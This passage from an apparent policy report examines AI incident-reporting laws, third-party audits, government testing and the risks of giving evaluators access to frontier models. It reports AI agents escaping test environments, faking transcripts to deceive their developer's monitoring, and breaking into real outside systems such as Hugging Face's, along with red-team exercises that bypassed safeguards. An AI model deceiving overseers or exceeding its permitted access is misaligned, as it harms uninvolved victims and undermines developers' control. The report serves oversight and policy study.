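| A frontier model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The second category depends on the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. The law lists the kinds of conduct that can qualify, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model's evasion of its developer's control, and the attack was both. But there must also be a risk that a single incident would contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Nobody has reported losses close to that, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count.

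The fourth category is the only one that doesn't require anyone to suffer harm. The research model was probably large enough to be a frontier model, since OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The category also requires deception aimed at OpenAI itself, and the transcripts that agents faked could qualify. OpenAI could answer that it saw no effect on its monitors' logs, but the law doesn't clearly require the deception to succeed.

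The exception for evaluations is narrower than Goyal and colleagues suggest. It applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", a phrase they leave out. ExploitGym tests hacking ability, not whether a model will deceive OpenAI, so the exception probably wouldn't cover faked transcripts.

The last requirement is the hardest to judge, and a lawyer could reasonably argue either side. Hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered, which suggests that the risk of a much worse attack had grown. But the deception was minor, and the law doesn't define how large an increase in risk must be to count as material.

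Snow also answered before much of the evidence was available, since investigators found the faked transcripts only after the hearing. The spokesperson's comment to Mission Local was general and didn't address deception. So Goyal and colleagues are right that the state did not treat the attack as reportable, but its origin in an evaluation doesn't fully explain why.

European rules might have covered an attack like this more easily, because the code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it's unclear whether the reporting duty would apply to an unreleased research model.

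### How the definition became so narrow

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis calls the newer bill "much narrower" and its approach "very light-touch". Lawmakers also weakened a provision on reporting hacking, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Under the final version of that provision, a company must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

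State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reports that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since called for a stronger SB 53.

The state could require a report whenever a company's model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. This would cover both the Hugging Face attack and the intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal without anyone having to estimate catastrophic risk. It would also cover some trivial cases, so the state might need a shorter form for those.

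SB 53 also protects employees who report problems, which could help the state learn about incidents that a company hasn't reported. If an employee who manages the risk of critical incidents tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a serious danger or a violation of the law, the company may not retaliate. This protection doesn't cover telling outside evaluators such as METR.

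### Audits required by law

Illinois is the first state to require yearly third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that neither California nor New York has a similar requirement.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. It pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result.

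Neither the auditor nor the company may have a "financial interest" in the other, a term the law doesn't define. The rule would presumably prevent an auditor from owning the company's shares. It is less clear whether it would exclude a firm with a commercial partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic.

The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks and published reports, including whether it has complied with its own framework and avoided materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit doesn't have to establish whether the models are safe. A company with an undemanding framework could pass, and readers could mistake the result for approval of its models, as they could with METR's review of OpenAI's tests.

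Auditors may also miss unreported incidents, because they check compliance with one section of the law and the duty to report incidents is in another. A later clause, on equivalent federal rules, seems to imply that audits do cover incident reporting, so the state should clarify before 2028 whether they do. Without such audits, the state would have little way to find out whether a company had wrongly decided that an incident didn't have to be reported.

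Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency agency and attorney general are also entitled only to a redacted version. This protects secrets from leaks at a state office, but the officials who enforce the law may see less than the auditor the company hired. They could still seek the full report by subpoena in an investigation.

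California lawmakers have proposed other ways to organise audits. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The defence would have given companies a reason to seek scrutiny, but certifiers might have competed for business by setting easy standards. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help companies and the public find out who audits AI systems, but it wouldn't give auditors access to companies.

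A federal bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, would require audits of frontier AI companies. Members of the House of Representatives introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack. It was still a proposal when Goyal and colleagues published their paper on 25 November.

SB 53 and SB 315 both let companies comply by following an approved federal standard if its incident reporting is at least as strict. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include comparable audits. But Congress could override state laws altogether, and a weak federal audit might then replace the one in Illinois.

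### What government testers see

Governments also get evidence about AI models through voluntary testing agreements. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

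The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, and sometimes gets access to more than the finished product. In 2025 OpenAI gave it a version of ChatGPT Agent without some of the usual safeguards and let it read the reasoning of the company's safety monitors. This helped the institute look for weaknesses in the safeguards. An outsider with an ordinary account would have had to infer how they worked from the model's refusals.

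The two institutes have published some of their work, including joint reports in late 2024 on pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Those reports described the tests and gave results, so they are much more useful to researchers than a total such as "more than 40". The total doesn't show which models the US centre tested, how long it had to test them or what it found. Some secrecy is reasonable, because results on an unreleased model could reveal a company's plans or help attackers. The centre could still publish the number of tests per company and how many tests led to changes before release.

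Government testers depend on companies for access and on politicians for their mandate. No law guarantees that the US centre will continue to exist. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements with it to fit President Trump's AI plan, and it had recently lost a new director within days of his appointment. A government tester that is independent of AI companies may therefore still face pressure over what it publishes.

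### The US study that stayed unpublished

Political pressure may explain why one government study was never published. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day exercise in October 2024 at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran it with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. About 40 AI researchers attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama model and an avatar generator from Synthesia, and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards.

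The organisers completed a report, but the government never published it. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former employee of the institute said publishing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden. The institute and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the public has only these sources' accounts.

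A harmless trick and a route to dangerous instructions could each count once toward the total of 139, so the total doesn't measure how serious the problems were. Company representatives attended the exercise, so at least some of the developers probably learned about the weaknesses, but customers who used the same systems did not get the report.

The government could have published much of the report without helping attackers. For example, participants found some categories in the institute's risk framework too vague to be useful. Other testers could have used that finding immediately, and it contained no instructions for misuse. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 later called for this kind of testing, so researchers may have repeated work the government had already paid for.

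### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A lawsuit can reveal information that companies don't publish and reporting laws don't cover. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes how 15 states jointly demanded more transparency from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Members of Congress had also asked for key records, with little success. In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information.

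Bonta sued the company on 16 November. He accuses it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law, and wants the court to impose financial penalties and order changes to its practices, TheWrap reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The best-known figure in the case comes from OpenAI's alleged admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Reports differ slightly on the number and what it counts. NPR quotes the phrase "over 80 times" from the complaint, while The Vanguard quotes the attorney general's office as calling the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". A loss of control is not necessarily a cyberattack, because an agent might escape its test environment without attacking anyone.

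One loss of control could also involve several websites or none, so subtracting the outside researchers' website counts from 80 would not show how many incidents remain hidden. That would require a list of all 80 incidents, with the date, the model and any outside systems affected for each.

The attorney general doesn't seem to have such a list. His office says OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions" about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The complaint says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Vanguard, citing CyberScoop, reports that the messages contained only general descriptions of some incidents.

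OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the company has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its agents did, and points to its technical report, the independent report, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. OpenAI did publish far more about the attack than SB 53 required. But its terms kept the investigators from examining its safeguards and its response, both of which California accuses it of getting wrong. OpenAI may have good reasons for some redactions, such as protecting affected organisations' privacy, and the court can judge those better than the public can.

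The subpoenas have so far given the public a number but little explanation. If the case continues, the court can order OpenAI to hand over more, some of which may stay confidential. But the lawsuit has revealed something that SB 53 might have kept private. If the 80 events had been reportable, the individual reports would have been exempt from public records requests, and the public would have had to wait for the state's anonymised summary.

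### Does the lawsuit discourage candour?

California's complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including a timeline of alerts that the company missed or misunderstood before the attack. The state accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. Lawyers at other AI companies could reasonably conclude that a shorter report would have been safer. SB 53 adds to the incentive to disclose less, because it penalises materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but doesn't require companies to discuss every near miss.

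On the other hand, staying silent would not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit over this attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and outsiders found other incidents from traces on public websites. California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public and obstructed its investigation, so saying less could have strengthened the case against the company. If disclosures could never be used against the company that made them, a company could protect itself from the consequences of an attack by describing it in a blog post.

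Both arguments have some merit, but they apply to different events. A company has little to gain by hiding an attack that the victim will probably notice, and much more to gain by leaving out an escape that it stopped itself, because often nobody outside the company knows about the escape.

The reporting laws don't resolve this conflict. In Illinois, companies will send incident reports directly to the attorney general, who can also sue them. In California, companies file reports with the emergency office, but the attorney general can pass them on, so he evidently has access to them. Neither law bars the state from using a report against the company that filed it, though confidentiality keeps the reports from competitors and journalists.

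It is too early to tell whether the lawsuit has made companies more cautious. Most of the disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made after the Hugging Face attack came before the lawsuit. Researchers could compare them with later disclosures to see whether companies still report incidents that nobody else had noticed and still describe the warnings their own staff missed.

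## What disclosure can harm, and ways to limit the harm

A company that discloses evidence may be sued, and rivals may copy its methods. Thieves may gain access to its models through an evaluator's account, criminals may learn how to misuse the models, and users may lose some privacy. Answering an evaluator's questions also takes staff time.

These harms depend largely on who sees the evidence. A company that shows a training log to three evaluators under contract can control what they copy and sue them if they leak it, but once it publishes the log, any rival can keep a copy. A company may therefore have good reason not to publish something but little reason to withhold it from a few vetted people.

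### Trade secrets

A company that learns which training methods worked for a rival can skip the experiments that failed. There is good evidence that people try to get such information. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. They also cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have built its own models by sending OpenAI's models large numbers of automated queries and learning from the answers.

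The Google case concerned an insider, and DeepSeek allegedly used the interface that OpenAI offers to developers, so neither case involved an evaluator. But an evaluator could carry know-how to a rival without anyone noticing, so it is only weakly reassuring that the paper includes no such case.

When disclosure helps a company's rivals, the company and its investors bear most of the loss, and the rivals' customers may even benefit. The public also has reason to want secrecy when a method would help other developers build dangerous systems faster. This is part of Anthropic's argument for redacting METR's report on its speedup.

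### Leaks and theft through evaluators

The clearest leak through outside researchers happened in 2023. Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the complete model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure, although somebody must have uploaded the files. Meta permanently lost control of the model because the researchers had their own copies. Evaluators who instead send queries to a model on the company's servers have no copy to leak.

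Unauthorised people can also reach a model through an outsider's account. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The contractor wasn't an evaluator, but an evaluator's account could be misused in the same way. According to the article, AI companies' own security is good enough to disrupt criminals and insiders but not the best-resourced states. An evaluator therefore adds most risk when its security is weaker than the company's. If a model with dangerous abilities is stolen, the public bears part of the harm.

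### The Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues tried to map these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts, mainly through three online workshops between October and December 2025. The participants came from AI companies, evaluators, governments and the cybersecurity field, and some reviewed drafts early in 2026. The project, which Google supported, covers only closed models and leaves out access by regulators and the police.

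The resulting matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means it helps noticeably, and "low" means it contributes indirectly or only a little. A dash marks combinations the experts judged inapplicable.

| Access to | Model theft | Rebuilding its abilities | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Use for real-world attacks | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts permission |
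|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, reading only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
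| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connected systems | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Permission to change a model's internals has the most "high" risk ratings. But permission to retrain let the auditors in the sandbagging game find the model they had missed. A company could reduce the risk by letting evaluators retrain a separate copy that never leaves the company's servers or reaches customers.

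One cell of the matrix, for example, covers the accidental exposure of evaluation results. Suppose an evaluator has a file of 40 prompts that got past a model's safeguards, and a staff member saves it in a folder that anyone with the link can open. A stranger could use the prompts before the company has fixed the problem.

Hurel and colleagues recommend three kinds of safeguard against this. The company would provide a secure workspace and software that stops sensitive files from leaving it. Both sides would train their staff and agree in advance how to handle unexpected discoveries. Their contract would set a common security standard and require the evaluator to report a leak. In the example, the workspace would probably have kept the file out of the open folder. If it failed, the company could start blocking the 40 prompts the same day, but only if somebody noticed the leak and reported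 it quickly.

By the matrix's definition, almost any sensitive file would be rated "high" in this cell, because nobody can accidentally expose results they have never received. The rating doesn't measure how often leaks happen or how much damage they do. The 40 prompts and a table of average scores would both fall into this cell, although the scores would help an attacker far less. The rating is therefore a weak reason for a company to withhold its scores.

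The evidence from real evaluations is also limited. The paper gives real-world examples for all eight kinds of harm, but only the LLaMA leak clearly involved outside researchers whom a company had approved. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and want to refine them with data from real evaluations.

The matrix also focuses on risks to the company and its models. *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, uses a similar grid to assess how wider access to models affects individuals, groups and society. A regulator would need both grids, because a leak that seriously harms a company may do little harm to the public.

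### Tests that reached real systems

Hurel and colleagues mainly considered harm caused by people rather than by misbehaving models. Two months after they published the matrix, models caused trouble during outside evaluators' tests. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described incidents, separate from the Hugging Face attack, at two of its testing partners.

The UK's AI Security Institute started a cybersecurity test on 25 July. It gave the AI agents internet access so they would work more like real attackers, and it switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure their full ability. The institute told the agents which simulated networks they could attack, but not explicitly how they could use the open internet. It found 19 events in which models went beyond the test. GPT-5.6 Sol caused two of them, both involving real outside services, and another company's models caused the rest. The institute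 noticed the activity on 28 July, contained it within about an hour and told OpenAI on 3 August.

The other partner, the security testing company Irregular, had meant to keep its test offline, but a configuration mistake connected it to the internet. A model then broke into a real website whose name happened to match the fictional target's. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July and paused the evaluations. The break-in harmed the website's owner, who had no part in the test.

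OpenAI responded by saying it would review its approach to outside testing in the following weeks. The review would cover how OpenAI identifies riskier tests, agrees on their scope and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also cover OpenAI's expectations for isolation, credentials and monitoring, when evaluators should stop a test, and how quickly they should report an incident.

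These are sensible subjects for a contract, but a company could use strict conditions to refuse tests it doesn't want. OpenAI's own test led to the much larger attack on Hugging Face, so the incidents don't show that testing is safer when a company does it alone. A fair approach would hold company staff and outside evaluators to the same containment rules. Some tests would become less realistic, because an agent without internet access can't fetch the tools a real attacker would use. Evaluators could partly make up for this by supplying common tools in advance.

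### METR's confidentiality rules

Evaluators can also reduce the risk of leaks through their own rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to details that only particular staff can see. When a company gives METR an unreleased model, METR assigns it an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers on that evaluation can query the model or read its replies, and they use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it means.

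METR warns staff against confirming that they *don't* have access to something, because a listener who heard them rule out four of five companies could work out the fifth. It also warns them about forecasting on public prediction markets, where a bet could reveal inside knowledge. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. An outside auditor examined the security of its evaluation platform for METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report*. A Type 1 report assesses the design of an organisation's controls at one point in time, so it doesn't show how well they worked over the following months.

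This protection limits what the public learns, because METR's staff may not use non-public knowledge when they comment on AI companies. They can point out that a company's safety policy lacks a recommended component, or compare two models' results on METR's tests, but they must support what they say with public information alone. Sweeping statements, such as that no company has a model close to doing a certain task, may appear only in official METR communications.

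Suppose a newspaper reports that no AI system can yet do some task, and a METR researcher has just watched an unreleased model do it. The researcher can't correct the article, so the correction has to wait for an official report, which the company may be able to redact. The researcher also can't decline to comment only in such cases, because journalists would soon learn what a refusal meant. Silence from METR's staff therefore doesn't imply agreement, and their personal posts don't necessarily draw on what they have seen inside companies.

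Keeping projects separate can also prevent METR from noticing patterns across companies. A researcher who sees odd behaviour in one company's unreleased model may not be free to ask a colleague whether a rival's model does the same. The rules still seem worthwhile, since companies would probably share much less without them, but they make METR's official reports more important.

### Misuse, private data and staff time

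Published test results can help people misuse a model if the results include the method. A criminal learns little from a report that a model gave dangerous help in 3% of attempts, but the prompts that produced that help could save the criminal a lot of work. Hurel and colleagues cite Anthropic's August 2025 report that criminals had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to develop ransomware and to automate attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations. They give no indication that the criminals learned how to do this from a published evaluation.

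Disclosure could plausibly help attackers, but the evidence for this is indirect. That evidence supports withholding working prompts and transcripts of successful attacks much more than withholding scores. Most of the victims would be people outside the company, so the company can't simply accept the risk on their behalf. Publishing test questions can also make a test less reliable, because later models may train on them.

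Studying how people use a model can expose private data to evaluators. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) notes that users entrust Claude with proprietary code and confidential business strategies. An evaluator who reads their conversations could see both, along with details about people who never used Claude. Training data can contain private information too, and Hurel and colleagues cite research that recovered some of GPT-2's training text just by querying the model.

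Privacy is a good reason to remove or filter users' conversations before outsiders read them, but a much weaker reason to withhold transcripts of safety tests, because the users in those tests are usually invented. Most of what the investigators read about the Hugging Face attack came from test runs like these.

Every kind of access also takes staff time, though this is a smaller harm. If two engineers spend half their time for six weeks helping an outside evaluator, that is six person-weeks. Ten such projects a year would take slightly more than one full-time employee. A large AI company can easily spare that much time, but the engineers who understand its monitoring system may be the same people who have to fix it after an incident. Good security adds to the work, and for every kind of harm in the RUSI paper, the company alone is responsible for the technical safeguards.

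A company can save time by asking outsiders to review its tests rather than repeat them, though a review is a weaker check than an independent assessment. OpenAI gives the time saved as a reason for the review of its gpt-oss tests, which needed computing infrastructure and expertise that few outside organisations have.

### Rivals who tested each other's models

Companies worry about what rivals might learn, but in early summer 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results that year. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, which covered flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and models' ability to undermine safety tests and oversight.

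Anthropic and OpenAI used developer interfaces with some safety filters relaxed for their joint safety tests, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*. Both companies published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) said that the approach supports "accountable and transparent evaluation" and helps ensure that models continue to face new and challenging tests.

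The exchange makes it harder to argue that behavioural test results for released models are too sensitive to publish. It is weaker evidence about deeper access, because the tests didn't require the other company's weights, training data or internal logs. The timing also helped OpenAI, which had already released GPT-5 and could point to reductions in flattery and hallucination, so any bad results concerned its older models. A company would have more to lose from a rival's report on a model it was about to launch.

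### Remedies for each harm

Companies and evaluators have already tried several ways of limiting these harms, though often only in part:

| Remedy | Harm it reduces most | Tried with AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction, with a reviewer's attestation | Loss of secrets and misuse after publication | Yes, in METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and in the Hugging Face investigation |
| Secure rooms and devices | Leaks through evaluators; exposure of private data | Yes, in OpenAI's summer pilot; secure hardware only in a small trial |
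| Delayed publication | Misuse; loss of secrets about unreleased products | Yes, in OpenAI's contracts with testers |
| Aggregate figures | Exposure of private data; loss of some secrets | Yes, in Anthropic's September figures on its agents |
| Researchers vetted by a regulator | Leaks through unsuitable researchers | Not for internal safety evidence; companies run their own schemes |
| Confidential incident reports | Legal and commercial damage from admitting near misses | Partly, under state reporting laws |

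Redaction works best when the conclusion doesn't depend on the secret detail. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a summary of an audit, with the auditor attesting that the summary is fair, and give the full report to its board. But a reviewer can't honestly attest that nothing material is missing if the company has removed the main reasons for a conclusion, as Anthropic did with parts of METR's November report. The reviewer could instead say whether the missing evidence makes the risk look higher or lower, which would give readers important information while revealing very little to rivals.

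Secure rooms protect evidence before anyone publishes it. Brundage and colleagues borrow two ideas from company mergers. A "clean room" is an isolated physical or digital place for studying sensitive material. A "clean team" sees the material but stays out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. METR's separation of its projects already works somewhat like this.

Secure hardware could go further by letting evaluators test a model without seeing its weights or showing the company the test. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. Evaluators who use secure rooms or hardware will still remember what they learned, so companies will probably still want limits on their working for rivals.

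Delaying disclosure works well against misuse if the company can fix the problem in the meantime. It helps much less with open-weight models, which the company can't recall. Software companies are used to this approach. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company reports flaws it finds in other people's software to the people who maintain it. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days before they publish. This deadline puts pressure on the maker to fix the flaw, and a delay without an end date removes that pressure.

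The excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 from its contracts with testers include some time limits on confidentiality. A model's outputs are confidential if the public can't yet use the model when the tester wants to publish. In one excerpt, other information stops being confidential after two years unless it is a trade secret. However, testers may still need OpenAI's written approval to publish, and unreleased models raise the same problem as in Transluce's pilot. A contract could solve this by letting testers publish safety findings about unreleased models after a set date, with technical details removed.

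Aggregate figures that combine many cases protect individual users well, but they protect companies less well because there are so few companies. Suppose four companies report a combined total of 120 escapes from test environments, and three have separately published counts of 70, 20 and 10. Anyone can work out that the fourth had 20. Totals also hide how serious each escape was.

### Vetted researchers and confidential reports

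Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers seek internal data without relying on a company's goodwill. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who want to study serious risks to society apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They must also commit to publishing their results free of charge.

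If the regulator approves the researchers, it requires the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide the data or suggest other data that would serve the purpose. The regulator weighs the objection and decides, so the platform can't choose which researchers get access.

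AI companies' own schemes lack that independence. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to apply to test its next models before release, but OpenAI ran the scheme itself. Article 40 wouldn't solve this as it stands, because it covers large online services, not models that a company uses only internally. A similar law for AI would also need stronger security rules for model weights than for most platform data, and a regulator with enough technical staff to judge whether a company's security objection was sound.

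Aviation offers a model for reporting near misses, which companies have the strongest incentive to leave out of incident reports. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe unsafe events, and NASA removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. People who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

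The AI laws in California and Illinois copy only the aviation system's confidentiality, since the states can still use a report against the company that filed it. An AI version of that system would need a separate body to receive the reports, and it would need to protect companies from penalties for near misses they report promptly. It should also accept reports from individual employees, as NASA does, because a company may not want to report its own mistakes. The scheme wouldn't cover attacks that harm other organisations, so it wouldn't have shielded OpenAI from California's lawsuit over Hugging Face.

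AI incident reports would be harder to keep anonymous than aviation reports. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year from a huge number of flights, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. A report that mentions an unusual benchmark or the number of agents involved could identify the company. The receiving body could hold reports until it had several similar ones and then publish what they had in common. In the meantime, it could privately warn other developers to check their own systems for the same problem.
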